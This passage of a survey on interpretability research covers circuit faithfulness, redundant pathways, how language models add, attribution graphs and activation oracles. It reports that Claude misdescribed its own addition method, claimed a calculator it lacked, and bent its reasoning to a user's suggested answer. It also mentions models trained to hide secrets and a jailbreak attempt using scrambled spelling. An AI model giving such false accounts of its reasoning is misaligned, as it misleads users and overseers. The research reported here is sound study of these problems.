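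Some of the restored heads carried information about the object being given. For 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, replacing the object's contribution with that of the word "snack" made the extended circuit choose the right name. An engineer working from a diagram of the original circuit would look for the cause of these errors only in the names.

A docstring circuit found by EAP-IG did not have this weakness. It matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of the model's correct answers. Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing errors necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, because a circuit could give the same wrong answers for different reasons.

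### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, measuring faithfulness by how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They then checked on new prompts how often each circuit gave the model's answer or, for the greater-than task, a valid year. They counted a pair as misranked if the more faithful circuit did worse on this second measure.

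They first made candidate circuits by swapping edges or attention heads in and out of known circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models. When the ablated values were replaced with values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of the pairs, depending on the task. Among circuits from four automated discovery methods, it misranked 13.2–24.4%, depending on the method.

Most of these mistakes made little difference. For the automated methods, choosing the misranked circuit lost an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, or one or two of the 100 test prompts. Some of the reversals may therefore be due to the choice of prompts.

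The losses were much larger when the team calculated faithfulness with zeros in place of the ablated values. On the greater-than task, this version of faithfulness misranked 53.4% of pairs of edited circuits, with an average loss of 25.5 points. But the second measure still used values from other prompts, so the comparison also reflects the difference between two kinds of ablation.

Geng and colleagues suspected that ablation causes misranking by changing the inputs to the circuit's own components. They selected 100 pairs that were misranked on two separate sets of prompts and restored the full model's values on some of the edges outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of edges that reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. They tried up to 50 sets of edges per pair, so they had many chances to succeed, but the reversals also held on prompts not used in the search. In 60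 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of edges was enough.

This supports their explanation but doesn't provide a better score, because the restored values may contain information the circuit could not compute by itself. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can match a model's answers without using the model's mechanism. Even a score that always ranked circuits correctly by behaviour could therefore rank a circuit with the wrong mechanism above one with the right mechanism.

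## Several incompatible circuits for one behaviour

Several circuits can tie for the best possible faithfulness score. The behaviour still has a mechanism, but it has no unique best circuit, so if software returns only one, the selection among them is arbitrary.

### Two pathways, each sufficient

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1:

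$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

The network always outputs X, and either node alone is enough to produce that output. The candidate circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every node outside it to 0 and compares the output with the full network's. {A} makes no errors, because Y equals A when B is 0, and A equals X. {B} makes none for the same reason, and {A, B} makes none because it is the full network. The empty circuit is the only one that makes errors, which occur whenever X is 1.

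If we look for the smallest perfect circuit, {A} and {B} tie. Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie. Requiring the smallest circuit also excludes {A, B}, the only candidate that describes the whole mechanism.

Researchers can tell the circuits apart by setting a node directly. Suppose X is 0 and the researcher forces one node to 1. If a circuit that leaves out that node is correct, forcing the node will have no effect.

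| | Output on normal inputs | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | X | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | X | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | X | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | X | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every column. In the paper's terms, an interpretability task is *identifiable* if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. This task was not identifiable from faithfulness alone, but it became identifiable when the researcher added these interventions. If some candidate answers every query correctly, further queries can only shrink the set of perfect candidates.

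The paper distinguishes overdetermination from underspecification, in which many models fit the same data, as happens with probes. The main remedy for underspecification is to restrict the candidates. Overdetermination usually requires more interventions, which are hard to choose in a large network because two pathways may be redundant on some prompts but not others. The paper recommends reporting all the candidates, as in "either pathway is sufficient", until someone finds interventions that tell them apart.

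### Counting every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that pass the field's usual tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible sub-network by itself, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron in these circuits a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations and the gates of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or roughly 45,500 in all.

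They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons. So the kind of intervention that identifies the mechanism in the two-pathway example doesn't always lead to a single explanation.

Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. Both figures are undercounts because the search skipped the largest circuits. None of these networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity is partly responsible for the multiple interpretations.

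Some networks with random weights happen to compute a logic gate without any training, and these also had several explanations, so training isn't needed to produce the ambiguity. Because these networks do perform the task, the result differs from finding a sentiment feature in a network that has learned nothing.

The counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list four algorithms that matched perfectly. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the two are not both 1. Another checks whether both inputs are 1 or neither is, then negates the result. These are the same computation with the labels 0 and 1 swapped on the intermediate neurons, and the published lists match them to the same neurons. The other two algorithms are also relabelled versions of each other and add only a redundant step. One real ambiguity remains, because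 either of two first-layer neurons can represent "at least one input is 1", much as A and B both carry X.

To test whether the problem extends to larger networks, the team trained one with two layers of 128 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers had 3,209 perfect circuits. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209. But those last layers again had only three neurons each, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many circuits wide layers contain.

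### Backups that hide a mechanism from ablation

In the two-pathway network, ablating A or B alone changes nothing, although removing both leaves the output stuck at 0.

Language models have a variant of this problem, in which one component takes over only when another fails. In GPT-2 Small's indirect object task, heads called name movers copy the right name. When researchers ablated these heads, others took over. McGrath and colleagues saw similar self-repair in 2023 after ablating whole layers, and named it the hydra effect.

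*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so a test that only removes her throw finds no effect. The remedy is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, in which case the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw.

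In a model, this means pinning later components to their original values so that they can't compensate. The effect of a set of components $M$ becomes

$$Y\big(a,\ M(a),\ W(a)\big) - Y\big(a,\ M(a'),\ W(a)\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the model's preference for the right answer, $a$ is the original prompt and $a'$ is an altered one. $M(a')$ means that the components in $M$ take their values from the altered prompt, while $W(a)$ means that the pinned components keep their values from the original prompt.

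Without pinning, the name movers in GPT-2 had an effect of 0.14 and their backups had an effect of 0.74, so a researcher ranking components by effect would have put the backups first. With pinning, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. The backups' effect of 0.74 without pinning also suggests that they were never completely inactive, since patching heads that do nothing on either prompt should have no effect.

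Nobody knows in advance which components to pin, so Vaidyanathan's team average over many choices. Their software, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of components have the largest joint effect, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. The team tested it on attention heads in three models, with five tasks per model, and measured faithfulness, necessity (how much performance falls when the circuit is patched) and specificity (necessity minus the average damage to other tasks).

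With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was barely better than patching heads one at a time. It scored 0.65 against 0.64 for necessity and 0.48 against 0.47 for specificity, and both methods scored 0.59 for faithfulness. Tuning raised JuntaLearner's scores to 0.67, 0.54 and 0.61, but the team chose the best setting separately for each task and measure, which favours their method. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. In Qwen3 it improved specificity but lowered the other two. The shrinking sets are better evidence that interactions matter, because the team estimates that they improved every score in all three models compared with training on single heads.

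Pinning can also put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces, because later components keep values that are no longer consistent with those of earlier components. It therefore carries the same risk as the patches that activate dormant pathways.

The best circuit also depends on what it is for. A rival method, which learns circuits by ablating everything outside them, found circuits with higher faithfulness than those from JuntaLearner's standard settings in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, but with lower necessity in 12. Faithfulness and necessity can conflict because, as in the two-pathway network, keeping A alone preserves the behaviour, but stopping it requires removing both A and B.

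### Different edges, the same copying

Two circuits can describe the same mechanism but differ in their edges because they describe it in too much detail. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for this in Pythia models, using the 75 copying circuits that mostly worked on one another's prompts. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target.

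Each prompt drew all its words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to very common, or from a mixture used as a control. For each of five models, the team found circuits three times per condition, using new words each time. They used ACDC, software that tries removing edges one by one and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the output.

Circuits found on the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits found on different bands. The table gives the average overlap of their edges, from 0 (none shared) to 1 (identical).

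| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain that carried over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

For the last column, the team started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one condition. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands nearly as much as on their own band, so they were not specialized for rare or common words. About 90% of them appeared in only one of the three runs.

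In every model above 70M parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strictly shared edges lacked. The strictly shared edges included most of a known copying mechanism. In this mechanism, some heads attend to the previous word and pass the result to *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. The models' internal states were also interchangeable. Above 70M, swapping states between prompts made the model output the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the prompts came from the same band.

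Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to at most 0.44%, which suggests that they are not wholly separate pathways like A and B. A model with a second, complete copying route outside the removed circuit should have kept working, unless the corrupted values from the removed edges disrupted that route too.

There are some signs that the circuits really differ. In the 1.4B model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou's team attribute this asymmetry to size, since the rare-word circuits had more edges. That is plausible, because on a subject–verb agreement task, where the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

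The edges found on only one band also helped that band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the team ablated with zeros, but zero ablation left the three largest models close to chance, so there was little room for a difference to show.

These experiments support the view that the copying circuits are different samples of one mechanism. They don't settle whether the model itself contains independent pathways. The team say that settling this would require ablating several circuits in a targeted way. The experiments also couldn't detect two bands using the same edge at different positions in the prompt, because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at every position at once.

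Describing a circuit by its components instead of its edges reduces the disagreement but makes testing less strict. When the team kept every connection leaving a selected component, the strictly shared circuit's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Much of that accuracy came from connections that the software had not selected.

### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

If circuits vary from run to run, one option is to keep only the parts that don't. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete examples from a dataset at random, run ordinary circuit discovery on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. Their method includes a component in the final circuit if the probability of selecting it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, excludes it if the probability of leaving it out exceeds $\tau$, and otherwise abstains.

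They prove that these decisions stay the same, with 99.9% confidence, for any dataset within $r$ edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

Here $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each example. The default settings for images are $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$. The fraction is then 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single image. Larger datasets allowed guarantees of up to 59 edits.

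On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits matched the ordinary circuits' 100% accuracy with 38–75% fewer edges. On ImageNet, the certified circuits for a ResNet-101 classifier reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, they reached 94%, compared with 7% for the full network.

A circuit that is 94% accurate is a poor description of a network that is 7% accurate. The image score also tests each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether certification finds the network's own mechanism.

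A stable circuit also need not be the only one. In the two-pathway network, a discovery method that always broke the tie in favour of A would return {A} for every dataset, and {A} would be certified. A method that broke the tie at random would select each node half the time. Certification would then abstain on both, leaving an empty circuit for a behaviour that has two working pathways. The theorem of Anani and colleagues proves only that the selection stays the same under small changes to the dataset, although they write that their circuits "provably reflect the concept".

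### Whether uniqueness matters

Papers on circuits often refer to "the circuit" for a task without arguing that there is only one. Méloux and colleagues connect this habit to people's general preference for a single, coherent explanation, and ask whether interpretability needs such an explanation.

On a pragmatic view, the incompatibility may not matter, because nobody has to choose between two circuits if both let people predict and control a model. The developers of DAS partly relied on this view to defend their method against Makelov's criticism. Méloux's team also point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

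The two-pathway network doesn't fit that comparison. {A} and {B} give the same predictions for ordinary inputs but different predictions when someone forces B to 1, so anyone with access to the network can find out which is right. A pragmatist has a reason to run that experiment too, because anyone who trusted {A} would fail to switch the behaviour off.

Realists, who think a network runs one particular algorithm, can accept everything in the example, since the network has two pathways and the interventions reveal both. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction, which requires a causal reason for leaving any component out. {A} would fail this test, because forcing B to 1 changes the output. Realists have more difficulty with a large network in which nobody can run enough experiments to separate the candidates. Méloux and colleagues think some questions about mechanisms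 may remain undecided for this reason.

The importance of the conflict therefore depends largely on whether the competing explanations have different implications for something a person plans to do. The copying circuits provide much the same explanation of how a Pythia model copies a word. But an engineer who tried to stop the copying by cutting an edge found in only one of them would probably fail, because the other circuits work without it.

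## Which algorithm does a language model use to add?

Researchers have used three different methods to study how language models add, and have reached three different answers. None of them is the procedure children learn in school, where they add 36 and 59 by adding the ones, carrying a 1 and then adding the tens. People who ask which algorithm a language model uses tend to assume it is similar to this, a single procedure with a fixed order of steps that works for every sum.

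*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that models do arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules, each held by a single neuron. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that models represent numbers on a helix and argued that they add by rotating it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that a model from the AI company Anthropic computes the rough size of a sum and its last digit along separate paths.

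| Account | Models | Numbers added |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in neurons | Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | 0 to 300 |
| Helix | Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | 0 to 99 |
| Two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 to 99 |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The studies of rules and helices used only numbers that the model reads and writes as a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one step.

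### Rules in single neurons

Nikankin's team used activation patching to find the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, the addition circuit consists of the MLPs and six attention heads, some of which copy the two numbers and the plus sign to the end of the prompt. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.97. In the second half of the model, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough to get the answers right.

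The team then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers. Many followed a simple rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180" or "the first number is even". A neuron with a rule about the result usually raises the scores of all the answers that fit it. For 36 + 59, one neuron might respond to sums from 70 to 100, another to sums from 90 to 120 and a third to sums ending in 5. Only 95 would get a boost from all three.

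An automated check matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule on a list the team had compiled by hand. The list was long and the standard fairly loose, since a neuron had to fit a rule on only 60% of the relevant problems, so ablation gives better evidence. Switching off all the neurons with a given rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and generally lowered it less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a problem brought accuracy close to zero, while removing randomly chosen rule neurons did much less damage.

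These ablations show that the neurons matter on the problems where their rules apply, but not that the rules work independently of one another, which is what Nikankin and colleagues mean by a "bag of heuristics". Removing the neurons active on a problem would reduce accuracy just as much if they were parts of one coordinated procedure.

### Rotation on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how models represent a single number. In GPT-J, the hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99 vary partly along a straight line and partly in cycles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they modelled the hidden state for a number $a$ as

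$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's activations.

On this account, the model adds numbers by adding angles, a method known as the Clock algorithm. On the circle of 10, 36 sits 0.6 of the way round and 59 sits at 0.9. Together they make 1.5 turns, which ends halfway round, at 5. On the circle of 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95 of a turn, which is the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10, so that circle determines the last digit. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles, so only the line distinguishes them.

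To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem and then patched in the hidden state that their formula predicts for the original number. In the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. Removing the helix's dimensions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole hidden state.

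The same structure appears in GPT-J's neurons. About 1% of them could complete 80% of the problems when the rest were held at their averages. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted cyclic formulas preserved about three quarters of that performance.

The rotation has the least support. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for the two numbers and, in later layers, a helix for their sum, but they could not isolate the computation that produces the sum's helix from the other two. A model could compute the sum another way and still store it on a helix. Tegmark and other colleagues had already found an alternative, the Pizza algorithm, in small transformers. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method.

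### Rough size and last digit

The third account comes from attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and predicts the outputs of the model's MLPs from a small number of active features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features in total. For a given prompt, the attribution graph connects the active features to one another and to the answer, and weights each connection by the size of its contribution.

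In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs features for pairs of inputs, which they call lookup-table features. A feature is active when its total input is above a threshold, here taken as zero. If each number makes its own contribution to the total $f$, then

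$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If a model computes a feature in one step, by adding a contribution from each number, the feature's values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active, meaning positive, for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so that total is positive. At least one of the other two values must then be positive too, and the feature will wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A clean feature for the sum therefore takes at least two steps.

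The team tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in Claude itself. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path, left the size path mostly intact and changed the answer to 98, as if Claude had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 for the last digit would suggest 92.

A test in a different setting worked better. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when Claude completed the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the correct year was 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey's team replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the year changed to 1998.

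Nobody knows what share of Claude's addition the two paths explain. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure this for their simplified diagrams, which omit necessary but routine features such as "this is a math problem".

### Whether the accounts conflict

Differences between models can't explain all the disagreement, because Nikankin's team and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Much of it comes from describing the same thing at different levels. For example, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a rule in Nikankin's account and reads a position on the circle of 10 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude that resemble Nikankin's rules, and they regard the two paths as coarse and fine versions of the Clock. They prefer the term "graph of heuristics" because the rules in Claude build on one another.

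The accounts don't fit together completely. Some important features in Claude respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, a pattern the cycles can't describe. The helix also may not apply to Nikankin's larger sums, because GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100.

The best attempt to connect neurons and circles is *Arithmetic in the Wild* by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), who gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Although the model represents the months in a circle, it doesn't seem to answer by moving six places round it. The model combines the month with the number at the end of the prompt, and probes could not reliably find a circle of months there at the layer where this happens.

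Patching activations in both directions supported this. When the team copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying activations from a question about months into an addition problem produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never produced a month. Even when the model got the month wrong, it had often added correctly.

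Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18 that the model uses to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The neurons form separate groups, each computing the sum on one circle, such as the circle with period 2, 5 or 10. Neurons that appear to implement separate rules can therefore work together to place a sum on a helix.

Some of this evidence comes from distributed alignment search, which can activate pathways that a model doesn't normally use. But the team also took directions from probes trained only on plain addition and used them to change the model's answers to questions about months. They had to amplify the signal tenfold, which suggests that the directions don't capture everything the model uses.

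A complete account of how Llama adds would not settle how other models add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on addition developed circles when answers were several tokens long. When answers were a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation depended on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights during training. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports largely independent circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. The mechanism may also vary within a model. Rai and colleagues compared five pairs of addition datasets in Llama, and for two pairs, the circuit from one dataset worked on the other but not the reverse.

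By July 2026, researchers had still not agreed on how language models add. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists pattern matching, parallel paths and geometric representations as alternatives to the bag of heuristics. The experiments establish that these models contain machinery for adding, and ablation shows that they rely on it. But the assumption that this machinery is one familiar algorithm shared by all of them is false, or at least unsupported.

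### What Claude said about its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph for its answer to the sum in that conversation contained the same two paths as before, with no sign of carrying.

Lindsey's team suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights to give better answers. The question "How did you get that?" assumes that the model has access to its own computation. Claude's reply is a valid justification of 95, but it does not accurately describe what happened inside the model.

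The graph supports the two paths more strongly than it rules out carrying, because the parts it leaves out could include a carry. Evidence from other models is mixed. More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, which looks like a mistake in carrying. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that sums needing a carry were no more common among answers that were 10 too low than among its other errors. *Modular Arithmetic*, by contrast, suggests that separate mechanisms handle carries. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also cites earlier work that found attention heads for carrying in models with about 7 billion weights.

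The reasoning a model writes out before it answers may be no more accurate. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples of this reasoning with their graphs. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the graph. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. In another version of the cosine problem, the user proposed an answer and Claude fitted its steps to it. The team chose these examples to illustrate different kinds of reasoning, so they don't show how often a model's stated reasons leave out what changed its answer.

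### Marking what the graph cannot explain

Attribution graphs do have a way to mark some of what they miss. The transcoder's prediction $\hat{y}$ never quite matches the real output $y$ of an MLP, and the difference goes into the graph as an *error node*:

$$e = y - \hat{y}$$

An error node can influence later features and the answer, but it has no label and no inputs. If most of the influence on an answer comes from error nodes, a researcher can see that the features don't explain the answer. A method that only ranks features would still put one of them first. Error nodes had most of the influence when a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and Claude refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

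A large error node means that the available features failed to capture much of the computation, and the model may still have a mechanism that better features would reveal. Such failures are common. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Even a graph with small error nodes can leave out part of the mechanism. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why it attends to one token rather than another. In one example, Claude was asked which year the Second World War ended and correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that the answer came from a feature for text that follows "(B)", but not how Claude had recognized 1945 as the right year. Error nodes don't reveal this gap because they measure only the errors in reconstructing MLPs.

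Adding the error nodes also makes the graph's version of the model reproduce the real output exactly, so matching outputs are not evidence that the graph is correct. A better test is to disturb both in the same way and compare the effects. Ameisen's team found that the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers.

Building circuits from the model's own neurons avoids reconstruction errors. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and got nearly perfect faithfulness from about 200 neurons. But a circuit of neurons has no error nodes to mark what researchers don't understand, so they have to track that themselves. Nikankin's team did this when they reported that 9% of the important neurons fitted none of their rules.

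## Tools that answer questions about activations in words

Researchers have to interpret the features and connections in an attribution graph themselves, but some newer tools produce explanations in words. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. A researcher can ask it what the other model is unsure about, or which secret word that model is hiding. The first question assumes that the model is unsure about something, and the second assumes that it is hiding a word. Because the oracle is a language model, it usually gives a plausible answer even if the assumption is false.

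### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made an oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. Its prompt names the layer the activations came from, followed by one placeholder token per activation and then a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, software adds each activation to the oracle's own hidden state at the matching placeholder:

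$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's hidden state at placeholder $i$, and $v_i$ is the activation from the model under study. The formula rescales each activation to the length of the hidden state at its placeholder, so the oracle can take activations from different layers without further adjustment.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions an assistant had received before a conversation, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activations. All the activations came from the original model, not from the fine-tuned versions the oracle later had to examine.

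The hardest tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without using it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model followed encoded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

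The secret word did not appear in the text, so these successes are good evidence that the oracle reads something from the activations. But every one of these models had a secret, so the tests did not measure how often the oracle would name a secret word for a model that had none.

### When nothing is missing

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, measured how an oracle answers when there is nothing to find. They wrote 25 pairs of puzzles, each with one complete version and one missing information needed to solve it. In one pair, for example, the complete version described a pool 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, while the incomplete version gave only the pool's floor area. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights worked through both versions of each puzzle, and its reasoning on the incomplete ones showed obvious confusion.

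The team then chose 54 neutral phrases from this reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information at that point. In a third condition, the model worked on the incomplete puzzle, but the team replaced the model's words at the tested point with those from the complete case.

| Puzzle | Words at the tested point | Oracle answered that information was missing |
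|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

The third row suggests that the oracle was responding to the words. When the words were the same, it gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, whether or not the puzzle was complete. It never correctly named what was missing. Without the third row, the first two would suggest that the oracle can partly detect missing information.

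The activations on such short phrases may not have encoded the difference between the two cases, in which case no tool could have found it there. A probe trained to tell the cases apart would have helped settle this. But missing information would not justify the 59% in the first row, where the right answer was "no".

The oracle failed in a similar way on arithmetic. When Jakkli's team asked which number the model was about to output, the oracle kept giving the same few answers, such as "the number 10" or "value of 12", even for 1 + 1. The correct results included −8369, 909 and 138. The model had to answer without writing out any steps, so it may not yet have computed a result for the longer sums. If so, the question had no true answer, and the oracle should have rejected it. This explanation is much less likely for 1 + 1. The team did not check whether the right number ranked high among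 the oracle's other candidate answers.

Many other answers were too vague to be wrong. A language model judge rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers on a varied set of problems as generic. Some specific answers were about a different subject. While the model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer described the model as considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

### Text inversion and the control without activations

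More than half of the oracle's training examples trained it to recover nearby words. It can therefore answer many questions by reconstructing the text and inferring the answer from it, which researchers call *text inversion*. Suppose the model has just written about modular arithmetic, and the oracle says the model is unsure about modular arithmetic. The answer may be correct, but anyone who read the text could have guessed it. Probes on random networks succeed for a related reason.

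To test for text inversion, Jakkli and colleagues took cases where the oracle had correctly explained why the model was about to reconsider its reasoning. They edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to reconsider, but kept the tested words the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and in all 8 it repeated a word from just before the tested point.

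An oracle may also answer from what it learned in training. The team asked the oracle about politically sensitive topics on which Chinese models give false answers. The oracle was a fine-tuned Qwen model, so it had already learned the censored facts. Its answers were comparable or better when the team left out the activations. Without this control, a researcher might have concluded that the oracle had found hidden knowledge in the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a similar test, in which the describing model received the original text instead of the activations. For some tasks, the activations seemed to add nothing.

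The oracle's answers did sometimes contain correct information that was not in the text. It gave a correct and specific reason for about 10% of 2,300 points where the model reconsidered, or about 5% after the team removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone. It also detected a faint push towards talking like a pirate before the change was visible in the model's writing. On multiple-choice questions about why the model was reconsidering, the oracle scored 66%, against 47% for a language model that saw only the tested words, but there were only 15 questions, so the gap is about three questions. The multiple-choice format also doesn't test whether the oracle can tell if there is anything to explain.

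### Better scoring and better training

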